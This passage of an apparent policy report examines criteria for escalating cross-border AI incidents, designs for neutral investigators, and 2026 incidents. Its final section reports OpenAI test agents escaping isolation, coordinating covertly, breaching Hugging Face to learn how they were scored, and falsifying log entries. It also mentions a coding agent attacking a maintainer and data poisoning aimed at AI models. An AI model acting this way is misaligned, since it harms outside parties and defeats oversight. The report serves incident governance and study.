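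The trigger for loss of control suits a first call because it depends on what the developer can confirm. If B's company could not confirm by midnight that it could stop its agents, that would meet the trigger, whatever had caused the blackout. The weapons trigger is harder to apply quickly because someone has to judge whether the help was expert-level, and the people qualified to judge may work in a laboratory or an intelligence agency rather than at the AI company.

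For irreversible harm, Gomez and colleagues divide recovery into four stages: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state, and restoring what it damaged in society. They give each stage a number *D* from 0 (full recovery is possible) to 1 (no recovery is possible). If an attacker has poisoned a model's training data, for example, engineers may be able to block the source, so *D* is close to 0 for halting the process. But repairing the model may require retraining it from the start, at a cost nobody will pay, so *D* is close to 1 for restoring its technical state.

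Nobody will know these values on the first day, so officials use the worst value consistent with the early evidence and revise it later. If *D* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, they assume 0.8. This is sensible when delay could make a remedy impossible, but it will make many incidents look worse at first than they turn out to be.

### Moltbook's exposed database

One example applies all eight criteria to an incident from January 2026. Researchers at the security company Wiz found an exposed database at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and got into it in under three minutes. They could see about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The tokens would have let an intruder impersonate agents, some of which had permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

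Gomez and colleagues had low to medium confidence that AI was a cause, since this was partly an ordinary security lapse, but they still assessed the incident. It was in scope, set off no immediate trigger and matched no earlier pattern. They rated the actual harm to privacy and finances at 2 to 3, which is too low to escalate. The harm was not spreading, and they found no irreversible harm with consequences abroad. The result was an alert only under the near-miss criterion, because the harm could have reached 4 or 5 if criminals had used the tokens, and other agent platforms could plausibly have the same weakness.

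They also considered a variant in which thieves had used the tokens to move money, and this one met the criteria for escalation. The result therefore depended on whether anyone had got into the database before Wiz did, and Moltbook held the access logs needed to determine this. A foreign government applying the same criteria would have had to rely on the company's account.

The grid failure would trigger escalation much earlier in the sequence. If B's company failed to confirm that it could stop the agents, that would be enough. Otherwise, the incident would be escalated for its severity, because it involved several deaths and a major infrastructure failure. The criteria do not specify who should then call whom, and Gomez and colleagues leave the choice of institutions to later work.

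### The stress test of ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. They chose cases to cover four areas of risk (cyberattacks, manipulation and psychological harm, loss of control, and weapons of mass destruction) and added some that they expected to be difficult. They noted which data were missing, then changed details such as the number of countries affected to see when the result would change.

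| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severe harm |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Harm across borders |
| Moltbook exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
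| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI not a cause of the harm |
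| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe harm from a cluster |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Severe harm from a cluster |

Of the ten incidents, five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. These figures are hard to interpret because the same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results. No outside assessor repeated the exercise, and there was no agreed list of right answers to compare the results with. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents cannot represent every risk and that other assessors might judge them differently. They recommend exercises with officials and companies.

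Some of their judgments are inconsistent. They discarded the Israeli targeting systems as a military use, although their written criteria exclude no domain. Under those criteria the incident would have been escalated, because they estimated its severity at 5. They say in one passage that the Grok images met the severity criterion, but in another they rate that harm at only 3 and attribute the escalation to its spread across borders. The training data case is also part of the Russian influence campaign, so the test covers somewhat fewer than ten separate events.

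The test barely covered the immediate triggers, which would matter most in a crisis. None of the ten incidents met one, so the only evidence comes from hypothetical variants, such as a version of the ricin plot in which an AI system was confirmed to be involved. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, a few months after the test, would have better tested the trigger for loss of control.

The walkthroughs also relied on facts that emerged later. It took intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors to connect the Russian incidents, some of them months or years after they happened, and three of the four produced no meaningful signal in any AI developer's systems. An official on the first night would have known far less. The exercise is therefore better evidence of where the wording is unclear than of how often the criteria would give the right answer.

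### Four ways that reporting rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the AI Act and SB 53, and identified four features of these laws that could leave incidents unreported.

Most of the triggers require confirmed harm. Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovers a theft may never learn of such harm, and so may never have to report the theft.

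The laws also treat incidents one at a time. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident, and the AI Act has no working method for combining related ones. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. A regulator that assessed each image separately might never conclude that together they met a threshold. Combining reports from several companies would require a body that can see them all, and Schwab and colleagues found no such body in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. The two studies share authors, so their agreement on this point is not fully independent.

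Some definitions are too legalistic to apply quickly. Article 3(49)(c) covers "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply it, a company's duty engineer would need to know which obligations count, what would breach each one and how a breach would show up in the system's logs. Gomez and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for such definitions.

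Both laws are written as if every incident has a beginning and an end. According to OpenAI, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which can't be treated as an event that happened on a particular day. The proposed criteria have the same weakness, because continuous harm in many countries would justify escalation at all times. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud every month and raise the alarm when losses rise well above the usual level.

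The requirement of confirmed harm is the most serious of these problems for two rival governments, because it delays the reports that a warning would depend on. The difficulty with continuous harm matters for public health but is unlikely to cause an urgent call between Washington and Beijing.

### The cost of false alarms

Removing the requirement of confirmed harm will produce more reports of events that turn out to be harmless. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitoring already generates many alerts that people must check by hand. Gomez and colleagues accept that escalating on weak evidence could cause needless alarm and reduce officials' trust in the process.

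As an invented example, suppose that companies notice 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which ten are serious. A strict trigger catches eight of the ten and also 20 harmless events, so it produces 28 warnings. A looser trigger catches all ten but also 150 harmless events, so only one warning in 16 is real. The looser trigger catches two more serious events but adds 130 false alarms.

The looser trigger is still worth using if missing a serious incident does more than 65 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is easy to believe if a false alarm takes an hour of two officials' time. But the calculation depends on officials taking the hundredth call as seriously as the first. If they stop paying attention, the looser trigger could prevent less harm than the strict one.

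False alarms between rivals can do other kinds of harm. Each warning reveals something about a company's model or a utility's defences. A government told that a foreign AI system may be out of control could disconnect networks or put forces on alert, and its rival could misread those steps. Companies may also resist a low threshold for alerts if every warning about their products reaches a foreign government and then the press.

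Separating alerts from escalation helps because a government can share a doubtful report without asking anyone to mobilise. The immediate triggers, however, lead to escalation without a prior alert, when the evidence may be weakest. A government could instead send an alert as soon as a trigger appears to have been met, and escalate if the company could not rule that out within, say, 12 hours. It would still need the option to escalate at once, because the delay would be dangerous if agents were already spreading through other networks. For a suspected theft of weights, 12 hours might be enough to find out whether the weights had actually left the company's systems.

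## Proposed designs for neutral and joint investigators, 2014 to 2026

Once one government has alerted another, someone has to find out what happened. In the grid failure example, country A has the utility's records, country B's company has the model, and neither government would trust the other to investigate alone. Cyberattacks pose a similar problem because states usually deny carrying them out, and between 2014 and 2017 specialists proposed several international bodies to investigate them. The proposals for investigating AI incidents are newer and much less detailed.

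### Three bodies for attributing cyberattacks

In 2014 the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, in which Healey, Mallery and colleagues suggested ways to reduce mistrust between states. The paper drew on discussions at a NATO workshop in Stockholm and proposed a council of states that would agree on who was behind an illegal cyber campaign and then rule on the dispute. Grindal, Kuerbis and colleagues explain in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution* that the council would consider only attacks serious enough to count in law as armed conflict, and that its findings would lead to enforcement. It would use data and expertise from private companies. According to *International Accountability Mechanisms*, Kenny's 2020 summary of a workshop in London, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council would ideally take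 part.

In 2016 Microsoft proposed an intergovernmental body modelled on the IAEA, according to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*. Microsoft's undated policy paper, *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online*, instead describes a non-governmental organisation made up mainly of cyber forensics experts. Government experts could help, but no government could veto a final report. Technology companies would agree to share data about attacks, and outside specialists would review the findings. The organisation would investigate only the most serious state-backed attacks, such as those on power and water systems, financial clearing or the core of the internet.

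The most detailed design came from RAND, in a study that Microsoft paid for. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, proposed a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. Their examples of possible members included Microsoft and CrowdStrike, but also Kaspersky from Russia and Huawei and ZTE from China. No government would have a seat. Davis and colleagues gave three reasons:

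- Governments often base their accusations on intelligence that they will not publish.
- They accuse each other for political purposes and would try to shape the findings.
- They would steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own operations.

An investigation would go as follows:

1. The victim asks for an investigation. Nobody else can ask, and the consortium can decline. A minority of members might be enough to accept a case, as it is at the US Supreme Court.
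2. A small team, often fewer than ten people, examines the victim's networks under a confidentiality agreement. Other parties, including governments, can volunteer evidence.
3. Members analyse the evidence separately and then try to agree. If they cannot, they record majority and minority opinions.
4. The consortium shows its main findings to the parties concerned, who have a set period to respond.
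5. It publishes its evidence, its view of who was responsible and how confident it is. It does not recommend any punishment.

Separate analysis would let companies keep their methods from competitors, which would also appeal to AI developers. But the process relies on the victim having much of the evidence, as victims of cyberattacks often do because intruders leave traces in their networks. After the grid failure, investigators would also need records from B's company, so they would depend on the suspected side more than the consortium would.

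### Why none of them became an accepted authority

Powerful states had little reason to want a neutral investigator, because one that could expose Chinese or Russian operations could also expose American ones. Participants in Kenny's workshop expected more support from small states with limited technical capacity than from states with strong cyber forces, because the latter wanted to keep their freedom to operate. The 2014 council would also have needed an international convention, and one speaker said that states able to agree on one would not have needed the council. A Russian proposal for an international cyber court had much the same problem.

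Excluding governments avoids this negotiation but also means working without their intelligence. Davis and colleagues accepted that the consortium would sometimes have to announce that it could not reach a conclusion without that intelligence.

An accused state may reject a finding even when the investigator is independent of governments. In 2013 Mandiant, a private American security company, published a report linking years of data theft to a unit of the Chinese army, along with more than 3,000 technical indicators, such as internet addresses and traces of malware. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, and its defence ministry objected that hackers can steal internet addresses. China might have found it harder to dismiss a body with Chinese members, but it could still have questioned how freely those members had worked.

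Governments and companies also made accusations in other ways. Grindal and colleagues examined 82 state-sponsored incidents from 2016 to early 2018 and found that someone had publicly named a culprit in 70 of them. Private companies, researchers or journalists did so alone in 48 cases, governments alone in 15, and both groups in seven. From 2017 Western governments increasingly coordinated their accusations. Such coordination only requires allies to trust each other, so it does little to persuade the accused state.

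*Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* defends leaving attribution to many separate groups, partly because a central body would take time and money to set up and would have to earn its credibility. Such a body would also have difficulty recruiting security companies, which sell the same expertise, and Grindal and colleagues doubted that governments would pay for an organisation that might uncover their own spying. The drawback of the decentralised approach is that security companies' accusations also serve as advertising for them.

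The United Nations has not filled the gap. Its permanent forum on cybersecurity works by consensus, Lawfare reports. France wanted one of the forum's working groups to deal with cooperation on managing incidents, but states agreed to only two groups, one on all the main issues together and one on capacity-building.

An investigator of AI incidents might have slightly better prospects than one investigating hacking, because AI systems can cause serious harm by accident. A state wrongly suspected of sabotage by a rival could gain from an inquiry that might clear it. States accused of hacking are more often guilty, or at least have other operations to hide.

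### National designs and the missing international one

Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommended an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents in the United States. The agency would be modelled on the boards that investigate transport accidents. It would look for the root cause of an incident and make safety recommendations, which developers could use to improve their systems and lawmakers could use to write better rules. The government would receive compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from people and organisations outside the compulsory scheme, and reports from the public.

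Such an agency could not make a foreign company hand over its records. It could still help foreign governments by giving them trained investigators to contact who did not work for the developer or an intelligence service. Joint investigations of plane crashes depend on national bodies of this kind. If only one of two countries had such an agency, its investigators would have to deal with a ministry or the company itself in the other country.

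*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and medicine. It identifies seven choices that designers of a reporting system must make, beginning with whether the system is for learning or accountability. Few systems manage both, because the threat of fines discourages voluntary reports, so a government that wants both may need two systems. None of the seven choices concerns who appoints investigators or how certain they must be. The paper also describes the investigation and analysis of AI incidents as immature.

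The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2025) summarises a closed discussion at the Athens Roundtable, an annual AI governance meeting, held in London in December 2025. The 36 participants came from 12 countries and included staff of AI companies and safety institutes. The findings are ideas that attracted notable support, not a consensus. One was that investigators often cannot determine which AI system was involved in an incident, how someone had modified it or where else it is running. Confidentiality clauses make this worse because they usually prevent developers and their customers from seeing each other's data. Nobody can then tell whether a fault came from the original model, later training or the way a customer connected it to other software.

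The Future Society found that the people with the most technical knowledge work at AI safety institutes, which have no enforcement powers, and that the regulators who have those powers often lack the knowledge to use them. If the institutes gained enforcement powers, companies could withdraw the access they now give voluntarily. For cross-border incidents, The Future Society recommended compatible reporting standards and secure channels for sharing information.

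Little has been written about an international AI investigator. The UN's Advisory Body only listed investigation as a possible function of a future agency. Neither it nor the two American studies worked out how rival states would appoint investigators, what evidence those investigators could demand, or what would happen if they disagreed.

### A short memo on a US-China system

*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* is an undated memo. It was probably written in 2025, because it refers to CnAISDA, which China announced in February 2025, and to the American AI safety institute by its old name. Its main aim is to prevent escalation between the two rivals, which could happen if one government mistook a small AI failure in the other country for a deliberate attack.

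Under the proposal, a government should report an incident in which an AI system caused any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for more than an hour

The report is due within 48 hours of the incident, through existing secure contacts between the two governments. It would contain a model card (a document describing a model, its intended uses and its test results), the nature of the failure, whether the incident is under control, its impact and the follow-up measures. A joint working group of developers from both countries would review the reports. The seven choices that Wei and Heim identified give a fuller picture of the memo:

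| Choice | Options in Wei and Heim's framework | The memo |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Mainly preventing escalation, with some learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, companies, employees, governments and others | One government to the other |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly safety, with breaches of infrastructure |
| Stage of the risk | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Harm |
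| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| Action after a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulation | Sharing and joint review |

Wei and Heim designed their framework for domestic systems, and its two goals do not include preventing escalation, which requires different choices. A careful report meant for learning can take months, but preventing escalation requires a call before a minister goes on television. After the blackouts in Mumbai and Spain, officials were talking about sabotage within a day or so, so a 48-hour limit is too long. It also runs from the incident rather than its discovery, so a government that learned of a failure after three days would already be late.

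The memo's thresholds are very low. Its limit for losses is $200,000, while the property damage threshold in California's law is $1 billion, 5,000 times as high. An ordinary fraud using a cloned voice could cost a company $200,000, and neither government would think that warranted using a secure line to its rival. Yet the memo leaves out near misses. It would not require a report if a developer had lost control of its agents but had not yet harmed anyone, although that is exactly what the other country would want to know.

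Low thresholds also work poorly with voluntary reporting. If each government reported only one qualifying incident in ten, the others would learn almost nothing from its silence after a blackout. They would learn much more if governments had agreed to report only a few grave kinds of incident and nearly always did so. A better version might require a call within hours for deaths, major infrastructure failures and loss of control, and leave smaller incidents to a periodic exchange.

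Choosing developers as reviewers makes sense because few other people understand how the most capable models fail, but developers would be judging their own products and those of their competitors. A Chinese engineer could learn from a review how an American model worked, or an American engineer could learn how a Chinese one did, and engineers might play down their own company's mistakes. Annex 13 handles these problems better because manufacturers' experts only advise the professional investigators. The same arrangement could work for AI if developers answered questions and checked technical claims but did not write the findings.

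The proposal gives the working group no right to obtain evidence. The group would review a short summary that one government had chosen to send, which is useful for reassurance but falls well short of a joint investigation.

### The evidence an investigator would need

Investigators of the grid failure would start with logs of what the agents read, what they produced and which tool calls they made. A tool call is an instruction from the agent to other software, such as a command to disconnect a plant. The logs need exact times so that investigators can match them to the utility's records. Companies have to start saving the logs before anyone notices a problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that saved detailed logs only after an automatic alarm would lose the evidence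 for many of these.

The record is harder to follow when several AI agents work together, pass each other information and keep notes in a shared memory. Sidhu and colleagues warn that existing memory systems may not allow investigators to trace what happened. If one agent wrote a false sensor reading into the memory and another acted on it an hour later, a log of the final command would identify the second agent but not the one that introduced the error.

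Investigators also need the exact version of the model, its settings, and the standing instructions that the developer and the utility gave it. A company may update a model without changing its name, so the product name is not enough to identify the version. B's company will want to fix the fault quickly, but it should save a copy of the old version first.

Changes made after the agents went into service may explain much of what happened. The utility might have allowed them to control more equipment, or someone might have switched off a safeguard that caused delays. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of such decisions, including who approved them and what risks the approvers accepted. A model card would not show these decisions because it describes the model before a customer has adapted it.

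Rerunning the incident can help distinguish the possible causes. Suppose investigators replay the evening 100 times with a suspicious email in the agents' inbox and 100 times without it. If the agents disconnect the plant in 60 of the runs with the email and one without it, the email was very probably the trigger, and malfunction alone is an unlikely explanation.

Models often respond differently to the same input, so one rerun without a fault proves little. If a fault appears in 2% of runs, investigators need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. Replays also become less reliable as they go on, because once the agents do something they did not do during the incident, the recorded sensor readings no longer show how the grid would have reacted. Investigators then need a simulator.

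### Secrets and restricted access

Some of this evidence is valuable to a rival. B's company would not want to release its model's weights, and A would not want B to learn the layout and weak points of its grid from the agents' logs. If the agents also served a military base, some of their prompts could be state secrets. The table lists possible ways to let investigators use the evidence without giving them all of it.

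| Evidence | What it could reveal | A possible form of access |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of prompts, outputs and tool calls | Customers' data, the grid's weak points, the developer's private instructions | A reading room without copying, after removal of unrelated customers' data |
| Exact model version | The weights, a major trade secret | The model stays on the company's computers, and investigators receive a digital fingerprint |
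| Changes after deployment | Security weaknesses and product plans | A dated summary that a neutral expert checks against the originals |
| Approvals and risk assessments | Legal liability and internal disputes | Private interviews and supervised reading |
| Reruns of the incident | A working method for attacking similar systems | Supervised tests, with the trigger left out of the public report |

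A cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash, and the hash does not reveal the file's contents. On the first night, B's company could send A the hashes of its logs and its model. If the two governments agreed on access two months later, investigators could recalculate the hashes and confirm that nobody had altered the files since that night.

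This would not show that the logs were accurate on the first night. To check that, investigators would compare them with records that B did not control, such as the utility's list of the commands it had received. They could use the same records to check that the company had not substituted a safer model in the supervised tests. If the utility had kept some of the agents' earlier prompts and answers, the right model should give similar answers to the same prompts.

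Removing names from the logs would only partly protect customers, because outsiders can sometimes identify people from the remaining details. The Future Society suggested trusted intermediaries that would collect sensitive reports and pass on anonymous or combined versions. Those versions would help other companies learn from the grid failure, but A's investigators would need the details of this incident. A neutral expert who could read everything and answer a list of agreed questions would be more useful to them. Both governments would have to approve the expert in advance, since during a crisis each would suspect the other's candidate.

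### How the designs compare

| | 2014 council | Microsoft's organisation | RAND's consortium | CSET's national agency | US-China memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | States, with private expertise | Mainly non-governmental experts | Non-governmental experts only | An independent board | Developers from both countries, as reviewers |
| Trigger | Attack at the level of armed conflict | Major state-backed attack | Victim's request | Significant AI incident | Voluntary report by a government |
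| Access to evidence | Company data | Data-sharing agreements with companies | Victim's networks and volunteered data | Incident reports as a starting point | A short summary |
| Standard of proof | Consensus | Peer review | Stated level of confidence | Evidence of the root cause | None stated |
| Result | Attribution and a ruling | Public report | Public report, with any dissent | Safety recommendations | Confidential review |
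| Names a culprit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not its purpose | Not mentioned |

Whether an investigation happens at all could depend on the rule for starting one. Under the memo, the working group would review only incidents that a government had reported, so B could prevent a review by staying silent. RAND's rule would let A start the process, but A could not make B's company cooperate. For two rivals, the better rule would let either government request an investigation once an agreed threshold had been met, and require the other to give a written reason if it refused.

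None of the designs gives investigators a reliable way to obtain records from an unwilling foreign company. International courts have not solved this problem either. A speaker at Kenny's workshop explained that the International Court of Justice declined, in cases decided in 1949 and 2004, to shift the burden of proof to a state merely because it alone controlled the information. B may have a duty to cooperate, but if it kept its records closed, A would still have to prove its case.

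The standard of proof matters because the parties may use the same finding for different purposes. Courts have used standards ranging from more likely than not, through clear and convincing evidence, to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and they tend to demand more certainty for graver accusations. A finding that is 60% likely to be right would justify an urgent change to the agents' permissions but would be a poor basis for retaliation against B.

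RAND's stated confidence levels are the best of these approaches for an AI incident, especially if investigators attach one to each finding. Suppose they are 90% sure that a hidden instruction triggered the blackout. If it did, they are 80% sure that a particular group wrote it, and if that group did, they are 70% sure that the group was working for B. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. A single statement of "high confidence" would hide that the investigators are much less sure of the government's involvement than of the technical cause.

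### Whether investigators should name a culprit

Grindal and colleagues describe a model in which attribution has three levels: the machine involved, the person operating it, and the party ultimately responsible. An investigation can stop after any of them. In the grid example, investigators might trace the hidden instruction to a rented server, identify the person who rented it, and then look for a government that had given the order. Forensic records may be enough to identify the server, but they are usually not enough to establish whether a government gave the order.

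The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, a film studio, shows how much investigators can establish without accusing a state. The FBI blamed North Korea but withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources, and outside experts disagreed about whether to believe it. In 2016 a group of security companies published technical evidence linking the attack to a hacking group called Lazarus, but did not accuse a state. Others could check the companies' work, and governments could combine it with their own intelligence.

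The main reason to separate fact-finding from attribution is that B's company is more likely to open its logs to a no-blame investigation. Separating them also lets investigators publish useful findings early, so that other utilities can protect themselves while responsibility is still undecided.

Experts from rival countries already accept a version of this distinction. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, divides the attribution of cyber operations into factual, legal and political parts to help states react without escalating. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by Chinese and European experts, similarly separates technical, political and legal attribution. Under its approach, only legal attribution can establish that a state has broken international law.

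The argument against separating cause from attribution is that the facts may identify the culprit anyway. If the logs showed that an employee of B's company had ordered the agents to shut down the grid, a report could hardly describe the cause without accusing someone. Knowing this, B might refuse access no matter how narrow the mandate was. It might also use the mandate to block awkward questions, by arguing that who gave the order was a matter of attribution and therefore outside the investigation's scope.

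Separating the findings from the question of who was responsible also leaves governments to make any accusation. They could quote the findings selectively, and the government with the better intelligence service or more influential media would have an advantage. Davis and colleagues wanted their consortium to name those responsible partly because victims cannot hold anyone accountable without a credible attribution. A panel that never named anyone would also do little to deter sabotage.

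For a first agreement between rivals, the argument from access seems stronger, since investigators without evidence can neither explain an incident nor attribute it. The mandate should still allow them to report the machines, accounts and instructions involved, even when these are embarrassing, and leave governments to decide whether a state was responsible. The two sides would need to agree on that boundary before an incident, because afterwards each would know which answer it wanted to avoid.

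## Who established the facts in the AI incidents of 2026

The designs for neutral and joint investigators were still proposals in July 2026, when AI agents attacked outsiders during two cybersecurity tests. In both cases the organisations involved investigated themselves. OpenAI also gave access to three outside researchers, on terms it agreed with them after the incident. In November a run of technology failures in the United States led people to suspect AI, and again the operators of the failed systems were mostly the ones who told the public what had not caused them.

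### The breach of Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without open access to the internet, but some of them found a way to exchange messages and then to get online.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet from OpenAI's research network, and an internal team notices some of this |
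| 27 June | After an alert, OpenAI's responders trace odd activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal store of software packages, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
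| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI, which nobody yet connects with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Fortune (2026) used Hugging Face's dates and dated the start of the attack to 9 July, probably because those dates include the agents' preparations.

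Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and did its part of the fact-finding quickly. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how Hugging Face used AI to work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

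Hugging Face could not tell from the logs whose agents had broken in. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so Hugging Face was unlikely to recognise it. Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement and, according to The Decoder, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the breach of Hugging Face's systems to OpenAI's agents by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an account at a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the breach. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement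 Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

In its first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is a fair description of 19 and 20 July, but the account omitted the alerts in June and early July. The technical report includes them and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI had told the maker of the software store about a security flaw on 6 July, the day after it found the damage. The software industry has long had conventions for reporting flaws, but it had none for reporting that a group of agents had worked together to exploit one.

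### What three outsiders could check

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, supplied the outside researchers. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, which by their estimate covered a little over 90% of what the agents did on their message board between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

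OpenAI announced that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions, and its technical report still describes the attack in much the same way. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. The agents had wrongly inferred that an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive that Wijk and colleagues identified.

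However, the investigation excluded the events of May, the later damage to OpenAI's own network, and how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation. As a result, nobody outside OpenAI examined why staff let the test continue on 27 June. The researchers could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. There is no obvious reason to doubt them, but Annex 13 does not give a manufacturer's country the power to remove information from a report.

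The evidence was also less reliable than ordinary logs. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified at least one entry, recording a different command from the one it ran. All the falsifications the researchers found were small trials of the technique. To review so much material, the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators of a future incident would want a second set of records that the agents could not alter. Hugging Face's logs served this purpose for at least part of this one.

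A procedure agreed in advance would probably have saved a few days. If AI developers had kept a shared list of contacts, any victim of an attack by unknown agents could have sent them server names, accounts and times to check against their own records. The question of whether the agents were OpenAI's own would then have come up on its call on 17 July. It would have helped more to treat 5 July as a near miss and require an independent review before the tests resumed two days later. That might have prevented the breach, but only if the reviewers had understood what they were looking at. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' message board was.

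The trigger for loss of control that Gomez and colleagues propose would have had the same problem, because OpenAI did not know until 19 July that it had agents to stop. Even after the disclosure, the company took until 29 July to find and shut down one remaining version from the same family of models.

### The UN Panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made the breach the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. The brief lists its sources as the two companies' disclosures, the METR investigation and wider research, all of them published, in keeping with the Panel's mandate. Almost everything in these sources about the agents' conduct inside OpenAI ultimately comes from records that OpenAI held, so agreement on that conduct among the company, the outside researchers and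 the Panel is closer to the word of one source than of three.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, and it offered options from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity rather than recommendations. It also observed that no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing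 reports across borders.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected to most of this in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They questioned why the Panel had chosen a case about agents, which they saw as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. They thought the brief shifted blame from the company to the model, treated the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed humanlike motives, and gave too little weight to legal liability. They also criticised the Panel as opaque.

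These critics dispute the explanation of the breach more than the sequence of events. They say the system "did exactly what it was built to do". That is hard to reconcile with the agents' instructions, which told them to use only one specified flaw in each target, and with transcripts in which agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. But the critics' objection to the conditions OpenAI created has some merit. The test designers themselves estimated that 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. Both the model's training and the company's decisions contributed to the breach, and an investigator has to choose which to put first.

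Rival governments would argue over which explanation to choose. If a Chinese company's agents had broken into an American company's systems, American officials might well prefer to blame the Chinese company, and Chinese officials to blame a technical problem common to all AI. A panel could reduce the dispute by agreeing beforehand to report on both explanations in every case.

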